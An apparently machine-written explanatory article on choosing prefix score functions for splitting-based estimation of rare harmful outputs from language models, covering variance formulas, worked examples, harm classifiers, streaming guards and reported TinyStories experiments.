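# Score functions for splitting over unfinished language-model outputs

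## What is splitting over unfinished outputs, and why does it need a score?

Splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of a rare event. It runs many copies of a random process in parallel, duplicates the ones that seem to be heading towards the event, and drops some of the rest. Each copy carries a weight so that the estimate still applies to the original process. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for the transmission of particles, and operations researchers later used it for queues. A language model is also a random process, which writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program can stop a generation partway, copy the unfinished text, and let the model continue each copy separately. To choose which texts to copy, the program needs a score to rank them, and the method's efficiency depends largely on how good that score is.

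### Naive sampling and its variance

The prompt is fixed, and the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. The model draws each token with probabilities that depend on the prompt and on the prefix, meaning the tokens generated so far. An evaluator gives the completed output a terminal score, such as a harmfulness rating, and the rare event is the set of outputs whose terminal score reaches a chosen threshold. The unknown quantity is p, the probability that a single run of the model on this prompt ends in the event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem in which the input is random and the model's answer to each input is deterministic.

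A model that looks safe on a single try can still give harmful answers over many tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. If a model receives a million queries a day and the probability of a harmful output is 10⁻⁶ per query, it will produce about one harmful output a day on average.

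The direct way to estimate p is naive sampling, which draws N complete outputs independently and reports the fraction that fall in the event. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N. For small probabilities, the relative variance (the variance divided by p²) is the useful measure, because an error of 10⁻⁵ hardly matters when p is one half but makes an estimate worthless when p is 10⁻⁶.

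relative variance of naive sampling = (1 − p) / (pN)

For p = 10⁻⁶, the relative variance is almost exactly 10⁶/N. A relative standard error of 10% requires a relative variance of 0.01, and so 10⁸ complete outputs. A run of only 10,000 outputs contains no event about 99% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton point out that an estimate that is almost always zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

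*Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) describes two main techniques for making rare events more frequent in a simulation while keeping the estimate unbiased. Importance sampling draws from a modified process, called a proposal, that produces the event more often, and then reweights the samples. Angell and colleagues do this by altering the model's internal activations so that it answers harmfully more often. Splitting keeps the model's own probabilities and changes only where the sampling effort goes.

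### One rare event as a chain of common ones

Under Kahn and Harris's rule, a particle that passes from a less important region to a more important one splits in two, and each copy carries half the original weight. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, analysed a version with several thresholds, or levels. Their example is estimating the probability that a queue grows to a certain large length before it next empties. Few simulated runs get that far, but a queue that reaches length 30 has usually passed 10 and 20 on the way, and those lengths are much easier to reach. Each time a run reaches a new level, the program replaces it with several copies, which continue independently. A run ends when the queue empties or reaches the target length.

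Let A₁ be the event of reaching the first level, A₂ the second, and so on up to Aₖ, the rare event itself. No run reaches a level without reaching those below it, so the probability factors into a product:

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₖ | Aₖ₋₁)

Each factor is a moderate probability that a modest number of runs can estimate. Multiplying the observed success fractions gives an estimate of p.

Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and there are six levels, and a run that has reached one level passes the next with probability 1/10. The program makes N attempts at each level. About N/10 succeed, and the program makes ten copies of each success to supply the attempts at the next level. The success fraction at one level has relative variance (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N. For large N the relative variances of the six fractions add, which gives 54/N, compared with 10⁶/N for naive sampling. The variance formula of Glasserman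 and colleagues gives the same figure. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5,400 attempts per level, or 32,400 in all, while naive sampling needs 10⁸ complete runs. For p = 10⁻⁵, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable count of roughly 10⁵ samples with levels of 1/10, against 10⁷ for naive sampling.

The number of copies made of each success has to match the difficulty of the levels. If one attempt in ten reaches the next level, ten copies per success keep the population steady, and Glasserman and colleagues prove that this balance is asymptotically optimal in their model. At the same success rate, twenty copies would double the population at every level, making it 64 times as large after six levels, while with only two copies most runs would die out long before reaching the event.

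The figure of 54/N depends on strong assumptions. The levels must be placed so that exactly one run in ten gets through each, and no run may reach the event without crossing every level below it. Every run that reaches a given level must also have the same chance of reaching the next, whatever path it took. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, makes the similar idealisation that the program can draw fresh, independent samples from all runs that pass a given level, and he remarks that real applications rarely allow this. For text, equal chances would mean that any two prefixes with the same score are equally likely to end in harm, which there is little reason to expect.

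### Two ways of splitting text

One form, adaptive multilevel splitting, chooses its levels from the scores during the run. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe it for any process that moves in discrete steps, and it carries over to text as follows. The model writes a population of complete outputs, and the program records the highest prefix score each one reached. The program then sets the level so that, say, the worst tenth of the outputs fall below it, and discards them. To replace each discarded output, it copies a random survivor up to the point where its score passed the level, and has the model write a new ending from there. Every output has now passed the level, and the cycle starts again with a higher one. A round that discards a tenth of the population multiplies the running estimate by 0.9,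 so an event with probability 10⁻⁶ takes about 131 rounds.

Some evaluators return only a few distinct values (the one Angell and colleagues used has five), so many outputs share the same maximum score. Bréhier and colleagues show on small examples that whether the estimate stays unbiased depends on how these ties are handled.

The other form pauses all the generations at fixed token positions, called checkpoints, and copies or drops prefixes there. Each weighted prefix it keeps is called a particle. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies one such method, sequential Monte Carlo, to language models. In this method, a particle with a higher score receives proportionally more copies on average, and each copy receives proportionally less weight. This is the rule of Kahn and Harris with a variable number of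 copies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) brings another, the weighted ensemble method, from physical simulation to text. It sorts the prefixes into groups by score, then gives each group about the same number of particles, however little weight the group holds.

Suppose a weighted ensemble has four particles, which all start from the empty prefix with weight 1/4. The model extends them to the first checkpoint, where prefixes A, B and C score low and D scores high. The low group has a total weight of 3/4 and the high group 1/4, and the program allots two places to each. It fills the low group's places by drawing twice at random with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and in this example it draws A and C. Both draws for the high group pick D, its only member. The copies in each group share that group's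 weight equally.

| Prefix | Group | Weight before | Copies after | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 |
| B | low | 1/4 | 0 | none |
| C | low | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 |
| D | high | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |

The weights still add up to 1. The model continues all four texts with fresh random tokens, so the two copies of D soon differ. If the texts finish without another checkpoint and only one copy of D turns out to be harmful, the estimate is 1/8, which four naive samples could never produce. With more checkpoints, the weights along the promising branch keep shrinking, so a small population can be used to estimate probabilities far below 1/N.

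### Why the estimate is right on average for any score

The argument uses the prefix value, which is the true probability that the model will produce the rare event if it continues from a given prefix. The argument works even if this probability is unknown. The sum of each particle's weight times its prefix value starts at p, because every particle starts with the empty prefix, whose value is p. Two steps then repeat, and neither changes the sum on average.

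When the model extends a prefix, the prefix's value may rise or fall, but these changes cancel out on average because the new tokens come from the same model that defines the value. When the program copies and drops prefixes, each prefix keeps its weight on average. In the trace, each of the two draws for the low group picks B with probability 1/3, and a copy carries weight 3/8, so B's expected weight afterwards is 2 × 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/4, the same as before. At the end, each output has value 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the sum is the estimate.

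This argument does not require a good score. Liu and colleagues prove the result for any finite number of particles and any way of grouping them, provided the grouping uses only information already available to the program and no occupied group loses all its particles. Bréhier and colleagues prove the corresponding result for adaptive multilevel splitting with any score. Earlier proofs assumed that the score was the prefix value itself.

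A misleading score makes the estimate worse by raising its variance. Suppose that in the trace A is certain to end in harm and the other three are certain not to, so the correct answer for these four particles is 1/4. The two draws for the low group miss A with probability 4/9, which gives an estimate of 0. They pick A once with probability 4/9, which gives 3/8, and twice with probability 1/9, which gives 3/4. The expected estimate is 1/4, but no single run returns that value. If the score had put A alone in the high group, every run would have returned exactly 1/4.

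Liu and colleagues measured this effect with TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a prompt for which about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ of the continuations count as toxic. When they grouped the prefixes at random, 91.2% of the runs returned zero. The gain, which is the variance of naive sampling divided by the variance of the method at the same number of samples, was 0.18, so random grouping had more than five times the variance of not splitting at all. The random-grouping runs averaged 2.14 × 10⁻⁵, which is 73% too high. The estimates had a standard deviation of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ between runs, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. The discrepancy is smaller than that, so it is not evidence of a bias. The splitting literature calls such a discrepancy "apparent bias". Bréhier and colleagues report cases where two scores gave confidence intervals that did not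 overlap, only because there were too few runs. An unbiased method can therefore still give misleading estimates when there are only a few runs.

### A finished event and an unfinished text

In the queue example, the length of the queue both defines the event and measures how close a run has come to it. Text has no such quantity. The terminal score applies to the finished output, while the prefix score has to rank fragments by what they may become. Zhao and colleagues face the same problem in sequential Monte Carlo. Their target depends only on the complete text, so the intermediate targets that steer the particles have to be defined separately.

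Liu and colleagues explain why running the terminal scorer on an unfinished output can fail, especially early on. The scorer mostly measures harm already present in the text, so short prefixes that lead to very different continuations may all look equally harmless. An answer can open with a warning and then give dangerous instructions, or open with eager agreement and then offer nothing useful.

Several earlier applications of splitting to neural networks score only complete objects, so they avoid the difficulty of scoring a fragment. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, split over complete inputs, such as slightly altered images. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, split over a language model's internal activations, and Wang and colleagues split over numerical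 representations of whole inputs. Copies of a complete object stay identical until the program disturbs them with an auxiliary random walk, which can introduce its own errors. Splitting over unfinished text makes scoring harder but copying easier, because the copies separate as soon as the model samples the next tokens, with exactly the right probabilities.

In *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese call the prefix score vital to the efficiency of splitting. Their term for it is the importance function, and physicists call it a reaction coordinate. In the toxic-story comparison by Liu and colleagues, the best score reached a gain of 2.16. Under the ideal assumptions, levels that each let one run in ten through would give a gain of about 1,900 for an event of the same probability. The shortfall can arise because the score ranks the prefixes badly,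 or because the prefixes do not yet differ much in their chances of ending in harm.

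## What would the best score be, and what does a worse one cost?

The prefix value is the best possible guide to which prefixes to copy. No program can look it up, but it is the standard for judging practical scores, and it determines how much variance remains when the score is perfect.

### The ideal score contains the answer

Write v(x) for the value of a prefix x. Finished outputs have value 1 or 0, and the value of an unfinished text is the average of the values it may have one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities for that token:

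v(x) = Σ P(u | x) × v(xu)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and xu is the prefix with u added at the end. Suppose there are three possible next tokens. The first has probability 0.9, opens a refusal, and has value 0. The second has probability 0.09, opens a hedged reply, and has value 0.001. The third has probability 0.01, opens an eager reply, and has value 0.1. The prefix then has value 0.00109, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the least likely token.

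In principle, a program could start from all the finished outputs and apply this rule backwards, but there are too many of them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ outputs of only ten tokens. They also point out a more basic obstacle, which is that the value of the empty prefix is p, so computing the ideal score exactly would mean solving the original problem first.

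Sampling does not remove this difficulty. A program could estimate v(x) by letting the model finish x many times and counting the harmful results. For a prefix with value 10⁻³, a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 continuations, and the program would have to repeat the sampling for every prefix at every checkpoint.

Physicists face the same difficulty with the committor, which Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021) define in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* as the probability that a process starting in a given state reaches a region B before it reaches a region A. For text, B is the set of finished outputs in the event and A is the set of all other finished outputs. The committor is the optimal score for adaptive multilevel splitting, but it contains the information the simulation is meant to find. For a toy model of the atmosphere with only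 six variables, Lucente and colleagues estimate that computing the committor directly on a grid of 100 points per variable would take more than 11,500 days, even at one millisecond per grid point.

In sequential Monte Carlo, the optimal twist function equals the prefix value up to a constant factor. Zhao and colleagues use learned approximations of it to decide which prefixes to copy and to change how the model picks its tokens. With the exact values, a program could draw each next token u with probability P(u | x) × v(xu) / v(x). These probabilities add up to 1 because of the recursion. In the example above, the eager token would come up 92% of the time instead of 1%. Every output would fall in the event and, after reweighting, return exactly p, so a single sample would be enough. But the weight on that sample is v of the empty prefix, which is p, so the program would already have to know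 p.

### Two sources of variance

Liu and colleagues derive a formula that divides the variance of the weighted ensemble method into a part that a better score can remove and a part that it cannot.

One part comes from copying. At a checkpoint the program draws copies at random within each group, and if the members of a group have different values, the draw may happen to favour the dangerous ones or the harmless ones. A group with total weight W that receives n copies adds

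(W² / n) × (variance of the prefix values within the group)

We can check the formula on the four-particle example from the previous section. Prefixes A, B and C shared a group with weight 3/4 and two copies, and only A was certain to end in harm. The values 1, 0 and 0 have variance 2/9, so the formula gives 9/32 × 2/9 = 1/16. Calculating the variance directly from the three possible estimates (0, 3/8 and 3/4) and their probabilities also gives 1/16. When all members of a group have the same value, this part of the variance is zero, whatever that value is.

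The other part comes from the model's continuation. A particle with weight w adds w² times the variance of its value over the next segment of text. In the three-token example, the value starts at 0.00109 and moves to 0, 0.001 or 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.01, nine times the starting value. No score can remove this variance, because it comes from tokens the model has not yet drawn. But a score can reduce its effect by splitting the prefixes whose values are about to change into many copies with small weights.

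When the number of particles N is large, the variance of the estimate is σ²/N. With K segments of text and a checkpoint between each segment and the next, Liu and colleagues' result can be written as

σ² = U₀ + C₁ + … + C₍K₋₁₎

Cₖ = Σ (π² / α) × (U + V), summed over the groups at checkpoint k

Here π is the probability that text from the model falls in the group, and α is the group's share of the particles. U is the average variance that the next segment adds to the values of prefixes in the group, and V is the variance of the values within the group. U₀ is the term for the first segment, which the model writes before any text is scored. The gain is p(1 − p)/σ², so splitting beats naive sampling exactly when σ² is below p(1 − p).

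In the formula for naive sampling, each group contributes π × U. Splitting multiplies this by π/α and adds the V term. If a group holds 1% of the probability and receives half the particles, its U term shrinks to 1/50 of its size in naive sampling. If another group holds the other 99% and receives the other half, its U term almost doubles. Random grouping does worse than not splitting at all, because it gives each group particles in proportion to its probability, so no U term shrinks, and every checkpoint adds some V.

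The proof assumes that the groups are fixed in advance and that each receives a constant share of the particles as N grows. Liu and colleagues' more successful scores form groups by clustering the prefixes present, and they treat the formula as an approximation for those scores. They estimate Cₖ from their runs to find the checkpoints where one score does better than another.

A score can look sensible and still leave V large. Lucente and colleagues studied a toy atmosphere with two regimes, one with a strong eastward jet and one without. The regimes differ most in the first of the model's six variables, so that variable would be an obvious measure of progress from one to the other. The researchers estimated the committor at 10,000 states by running 100 simulations from each. In the middle range of the variable, the committor varied widely among states with the same value, and its distribution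 had two separate peaks. The average committor at each value changed smoothly, which hid this variation.

### Grouping, ranking and relative size

How much the score must get right depends on the method. A weighted ensemble that gives every group the same number of particles only needs groups whose members have similar values. The score does not have to predict those values, and the program does not have to identify the dangerous group. So Liu and colleagues can group prefixes by the model's internal activations, even though these are not estimates of harm.

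Adaptive multilevel splitting needs a correct ranking, and any transformation that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms, leaves its choices unchanged.

A twist function must also get the ratios between prefixes right, because sequential Monte Carlo copies each prefix in proportion to the function's output. If two prefixes have values 0.01 and 0.0001, the better one should get 100 times as many copies on average. A twist function that is wrong by the same factor for both keeps this ratio, since the factor cancels. One that returns the squares of the values still ranks the prefixes correctly, but it raises the ratio to 10,000.

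The values also matter to a weighted ensemble if the program wants to do better than equal shares. Minimising Cₖ under the condition that the shares add up to 1 gives

α proportional to π × √(U + V)

Suppose the groups are so fine that all members of a group have the same value v, which makes V zero. At the last checkpoint, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the output ends in the event, so U = v(1 − v), which is almost equal to v when v is small. The number of particles per unit of probability should therefore be roughly proportional to the square root of the prefix value. A prefix with value 0.01 should get ten times as many copies as one with value 0.0001. If the model continues the prefixes with its own probabilities, copying in proportion to the value itself would put too much effort into the most promising ones.

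The factor 1 − v matters for prefixes that are almost certain to end in harm, because extra copies of them add little information. At earlier checkpoints, U measures how far the value is likely to move in the next segment. So if two prefixes have the same value, the one whose outcome depends more on the next few tokens can deserve more effort.

### A two-step example

Suppose we use a single checkpoint, midway through the output. At that point, a share e of the prefixes is vulnerable. Each vulnerable prefix leads to a harmful output with probability q, and the other prefixes never do. The probability of a harmful output is therefore p = eq. If e = q = 10⁻³, then p = 10⁻⁶.

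A score that identifies the vulnerable prefixes exactly produces two groups with V = 0. The harmless group also has U = 0, so almost all the particles can go to the vulnerable one. Two terms remain:

U₀ = e(1 − e)q² ≈ 10⁻⁹

C₁ = e²q(1 − q) ≈ 10⁻⁹

Together they give σ² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ and a gain of about 500. If the two groups get equal shares, C₁ doubles and the gain falls to 334.

The score in this example is perfect, but the relative variance is still 2,000/N, far above the 54/N of the six-level example in the previous section. This is because the value rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1 in two jumps of a factor of 1,000, while the six levels divided the same rise into steps of a factor of ten. Cérou, Martel and Rousset (2022), in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, give the limiting case, in which the value rises continuously and adaptive multilevel splitting uses the committor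 as its score. The relative variance is then ln(1/p)/N, or 13.8/N for p = 10⁻⁶, although the algorithm also has to rewrite about 13.8 outputs per particle. Text may not behave this way, because one token can change the value abruptly. If e were 1, so that all prefixes were equally vulnerable, there would be no gain.

Now suppose that the score misses a tenth of the vulnerable prefixes, so they fall in the low group with all the harmless ones. The low group holds about 99.9% of the probability and has a 10⁻⁷ chance of harm, so it adds at least 10⁻⁷ to σ², even if it receives every particle. That is already 50 times the total for the perfect score. The best division gives the low group 92% of the particles, and the gain is 8.4. If a program relied on the score and gave 99% of the particles to the flagged prefixes, the gain would be only 0.1, which is ten times worse than naive sampling.

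The table applies the variance formula to several kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless prefix that the score places in the vulnerable group.

| Score at the checkpoint | Gain with the best shares | Gain with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 500 | 334 |
| Misses 0.1% of vulnerable prefixes | 200 | 200 |
| Misses 1% | 55 | 44 |
| Misses 10% | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Misses none, 1 false alarm per vulnerable prefix | 334 | 200 |
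| Misses none, 9 false alarms per vulnerable prefix | 91 | 48 |
| Misses none, 99 false alarms per vulnerable prefix | 9.9 | 5.0 |

Missing one vulnerable prefix in ten reduces the gain slightly more than raising 99 false alarms for each real one. A false alarm wastes some copies. If the flagged group has probability f, the gain is about 1/(q + f), and f can be many times e and still be small. A miss leaves a dangerous prefix in a group whose particles carry large weights, where the program does little better than naive sampling. If missed prefixes account for a share m of the harmful outputs, the gain cannot exceed about 1/m, however well the score handles the rest. A cut-off that is far too loose for a content filter can therefore suit splitting.

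Unnecessary groups also reduce the gain when every group gets an equal share, because they leave fewer particles for the vulnerable group. Suppose the score is exact, but the program divides the harmless prefixes into 99 groups and gives all 100 groups equal shares. The vulnerable group then receives only 1% of the particles, and the gain drops to 9.9. With the best shares, dividing a group further never increases Cₖ, but equal shares are convenient when nobody knows which group is dangerous.

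The estimate eventually converges even with a bad score. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance is at most K/(2aN), where a is the smallest share of the particles that any occupied group receives. This bound is of little practical use for rare events. With ten segments, ten equal groups and p = 10⁻⁶, it guarantees a relative error of 10% only at 5 × 10¹⁵ particles, whereas naive sampling needs 10⁸.

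### Why most estimates come out too low

A mediocre score also affects the typical run. Cérou and colleagues describe the usual pattern in rare-event simulation, in which most runs underestimate the probability and a few overestimate it by a lot. This pattern makes the estimates look biased, and the two-step example shows how it arises.

With 100,000 particles, the best shares, and the score that misses a tenth of the vulnerable prefixes, about 99 runs out of 100 have no missed prefix that turns harmful. Their estimates include only harm from prefixes the score caught, so they average 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 10% too low. In the remaining run, one missed prefix turns harmful, and its particle's weight of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ raises the estimate to about twelve times the true probability. Someone who makes 20 runs has an 83% chance of never seeing this, and the spread of estimates among the ordinary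 runs doesn't reveal it. If the score missed nine tenths of the vulnerable prefixes, the estimates from the ordinary runs would average only a tenth of the true probability.

A small set of runs can also err in the other direction if it happens to include one of the large estimates, as the random-grouping runs on toxic stories did.

Cérou and colleagues attribute the pattern to two kinds of simulated path. Most paths that reach a given level get there in the easiest way, and may then have very little chance of reaching the event. A few lucky paths reach the level at a much better place, and these dominate the variance. The variance barely depends on how low the ordinary estimates are. If an estimator usually returns a tiny number and rarely returns 1, its variance is nearly the same whatever the tiny number is.

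A run can find many harmful outputs and still give a wrong estimate. Lucente and colleagues note that a score that is "not too bad, but not very good" can produce rare events efficiently while giving probabilities that appear biased. In the two-step example, an ordinary run gets nearly all its harmful outputs from the flagged group and none from a missed prefix.

A score does not have to equal the committor to avoid this. Cérou and colleagues study continuous processes in which the event becomes rare as the noise shrinks, and they take the number of particles to infinity first. They give a sufficient condition for the relative variance to grow more slowly than exponentially as the noise shrinks. At each level of the score, the state that is easiest to reach from the start, where paths typically arrive, must also have the best chance of going on to the event.

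They do not prove this for text, but the condition suggests what can go wrong there. If answers most often get a high score by refusing while repeating the request's alarming words, the program will fill its high groups with refusals. The condition also depends on the starting point, which for a language model is the prompt. A score that is efficient for one prompt may not be for another, so good results on one prompt are weak evidence that the same score will work on the next.

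## Can a harm classifier judge an unfinished answer?

The simplest prefix score comes from the classifier that defines the event. At each checkpoint, the program gives the classifier the unfinished text as if it were a complete answer, and groups the prefixes by the result. This needs no extra training or access to the model's internals. The score usually becomes more informative as the text grows, and at the last token it equals the terminal score. Because p is the probability that this classifier flags an output, its mistakes about finished outputs don't matter here. But its mistakes about fragments make the score less useful, because they put prefixes with very different values into the same group.

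### Harm on the page and harm to come

A trace by Liu and colleagues shows how much the harm already in a text can differ from its prefix value. TinyStories-33M continues the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", and the toxicity classifier ToxiGuardrail scores the text every four tokens. Outputs that score 7 or more count as toxic. After four tokens, ordinary stories about a girl or a dog score about −6, and a story about a "stubborn donkey" scores −1.19. After eight tokens, the donkey story drops to −4.13, closer to the ordinary stories. Its score then climbs to 0.68 and 6.33, and one of its endings, only twelve tokens after the drop, scores 9.29.

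Part of the problem is that developers usually train harm classifiers on whole responses. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. In splitting, all the prefixes share one prompt, so a classifier that relied on the prompt would give them all the same score, and the program could not rank them. Such a classifier could still do well on benchmarks, because they mix many prompts.

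A classifier that does read the answer can still misjudge sensitive subjects. Harmful and harmless answers about weapons or drugs share much of their vocabulary, as *HaloGuard 2.0* points out, and a refusal often repeats the request it refuses. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that classifiers without access to later tokens flag too much sensitive but harmless text and also do worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For splitting, missing a harmful prefix does more damage than a false alarm.

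A separate refusal label could help with quoted requests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers that provide one. On complete responses from two benchmarks, the version with 4 billion parameters detects more than 98% of the refusals, but on one of the benchmarks about 17% of the responses it labels as refusals are not refusals. An answer can also begin with a refusal and then comply. Putting apparent refusals in their own group, with a fair number of particles, is therefore safer than treating them as harmless.

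### Classifiers trained for live moderation

Streaming guards are classifiers that score a response while the model is still writing it, so a service can stop a harmful answer before the user has read much of it. They seem well suited to splitting because they work on prefixes. Many also need little compute, whereas a conventional classifier has to reread the whole prefix each time, which becomes slow for long answers. *PGuard* (2026) estimates the risk from the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers the model computes for the latest token, in the same pass that predicts the next token. *Kelp* (2025) describes two earlier guards of this kind. One adds a classification layer beside the layer that predicts the next token, and the other is a linear classifier trained on token-by-token harm labels for 29,000 prompts and responses.

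Streaming guards lose little accuracy over a whole response. Averaged over seven English benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) of 81.8, against 83.7 for the version that reads the finished response. For the 8-billion-parameter versions, the scores are 81.1 and 83.9. But the streaming guard can flag a response at any point, so these scores are weak evidence of its accuracy on the first few tokens.

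The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also measures how soon the guard flags harm. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. The guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that also included the model's reasoning before its answer. These are good results for detecting harm soon after it appears, but splitting needs a signal before then.

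The way the developers labelled the training data explains the difference. To find the token at which a response turns harmful, they had several language models complete each prefix many times. A prefix passed this test if at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial. Some prefixes passed without containing anything harmful themselves, so another language model judged each one on its existing content and was told not to predict what would follow. The developers labelled a token harmful only if the prefix ending there met both criteria.

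The first test comes close to estimating the prefix value, although it uses other models' continuations. The labels discard most of that information. A splitting program may have to distinguish a prefix value of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁵, but both are far below the 85% cut-off and so get the same label. The second test discards more by removing the label from prefixes that are harmless so far but likely to lead to harm, which are the most important ones for a splitting program to find.

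*Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a guard to forecast how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix will be. On a streaming benchmark, this guard caught more harmful responses, and more of them in time, than a comparable guard trained on the point where harm begins. A forecast is closer to the prefix value than a judgment of the text so far is. But success at moderation does not show that the forecasts can tell very small probabilities apart.

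The score can also jump from one token to the next. *SentGuard* (2026) attributes token-level guards' unstable decisions and frequent false positives to fragmented meaning, and judges completed sentences instead. Qwen3Guard raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look harmful. A splitting program that scores prefixes at fixed token positions will often cut a sentence in half. It could reduce this noise by scoring only the completed sentences in each prefix.

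### Grouping by internal representations first

Liu and colleagues build on earlier findings that a model's hidden states can predict the safety of its answer from the first few tokens. Their method groups prefixes with similar hidden states but does not identify which groups are dangerous. Unlike the streaming guards, it involves no training to recognise harm.

For each prefix, the program averages the hidden states of the generated tokens from one layer of the model. It scales the average to length 1 and reduces it to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prefixes differ most. At each checkpoint, the k-means algorithm then finds 12 cluster centres, and the program groups each prefix with its nearest centre. Later in the text, when the classifier has more text to score, the program groups prefixes by the classifier's score instead. The estimate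 stays unbiased after this switch because the proof allows a different grouping at every checkpoint.

The toxic-story experiments use outputs of 20 tokens, checkpoints every 4 tokens and 14,336 particles per run. In the main comparison, the prompt is about a girl who tries to open a huge cabinet, and a score of 3 or more counts as toxic. The most efficient version in that comparison averages the hidden states of the fourth and last layer. It groups by clusters at tokens 4 and 8 and by the classifier's score at tokens 12 and 16.

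| Grouping | Outputs in the event | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Classifier alone | 97.3% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 4, then classifier | 76.7% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

A naive run of this size would return zero about 84% of the time. Splitting with the classifier's score almost never returns zero, and almost all its final outputs are toxic. Yet its variance is 2.6 times that of naive sampling, probably because low-scoring prefixes keep large weights. At the first checkpoint, the lowest score group holds about half the probability but receives the same number of particles as any other group. With at least twelve groups in use, its particles carry at least six times the average weight, so a toxic story that grows out of this group can distort the estimate.

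Liu and colleagues estimated how much variance the grouping added at each checkpoint. Groups based on hidden states added less than the classifier's groups at most checkpoints, and the contribution often fell after the switch, which supports using the two scores in that order. However, the estimates come from the runs themselves, so a run that finds no toxic stories provides no variance to measure. Random grouping was the worst method, yet its estimated contribution was zero at every checkpoint.

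Users cannot read the hidden states of models that are available only through an interface. For these models, Liu and colleagues suggest clustering the output of a separate text-embedding model instead, but they have not tested this approach.

### How reliable are these gains?

The reference probability for the cabinet prompt, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from 1,048,576 naive samples, of which 13 were toxic. A count of 13 has a standard error of about 28%, and the average of 40 runs with the best grouping has a standard error of about 25%, so two correct methods could easily differ by a third. The relative errors in the comparison are 4.2% for this grouping, 1.0% for another version and 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. These are too small, given the standard errors, to show which method is more accurate.

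The gain depends on the spread between runs, which is also uncertain. If the estimates followed a bell curve, a measured gain of 2.16 from 40 runs would be compatible with a true gain of about 1.3 to 3.2. The estimates are skewed, so the actual range is wider. There may also have been fewer than 40 runs, since the shares of weighted-ensemble runs that returned zero on this prompt are all multiples of 1/34.

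When layer 2 replaced layer 4 and nothing else changed, the standard deviation rose from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.74 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a gain of only 0.006. A single run that returned about 2 × 10⁻³, more than 150 times the reference, would explain both the mean and the standard deviation. Layer 4 could also produce such a run if the experiment continued.

Liu and colleagues tried 32 versions on the cabinet prompt, using 16 ways of representing a prefix and switching at either token 8 or token 12 for each. The three in their main comparison are among the four with the smallest relative errors, so selection probably makes them look more accurate than they are. Of the 32 average estimates, 21 are below the reference, and the highest is nearly six times the reference. The mean of all 32 is 1.22 × 10⁻⁵, within 2% of the reference. An unbiased but skewed estimator should produce this pattern, which is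 better evidence that the method is correct than the small error of any one version.

The researchers also tested three other prompts. The table shows the gains, with the layer-4 version and the switch at token 8 throughout.

| Prompt | Reference probability | Toxic reference samples | Random | Classifier alone | Layer 4, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There was a…" | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 23 | 0.21 | 23.6 | 2.48 |
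| Cabinet | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.16 |
| Rhinoceros | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Ben and Tom | 9.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 95 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 0.64 |

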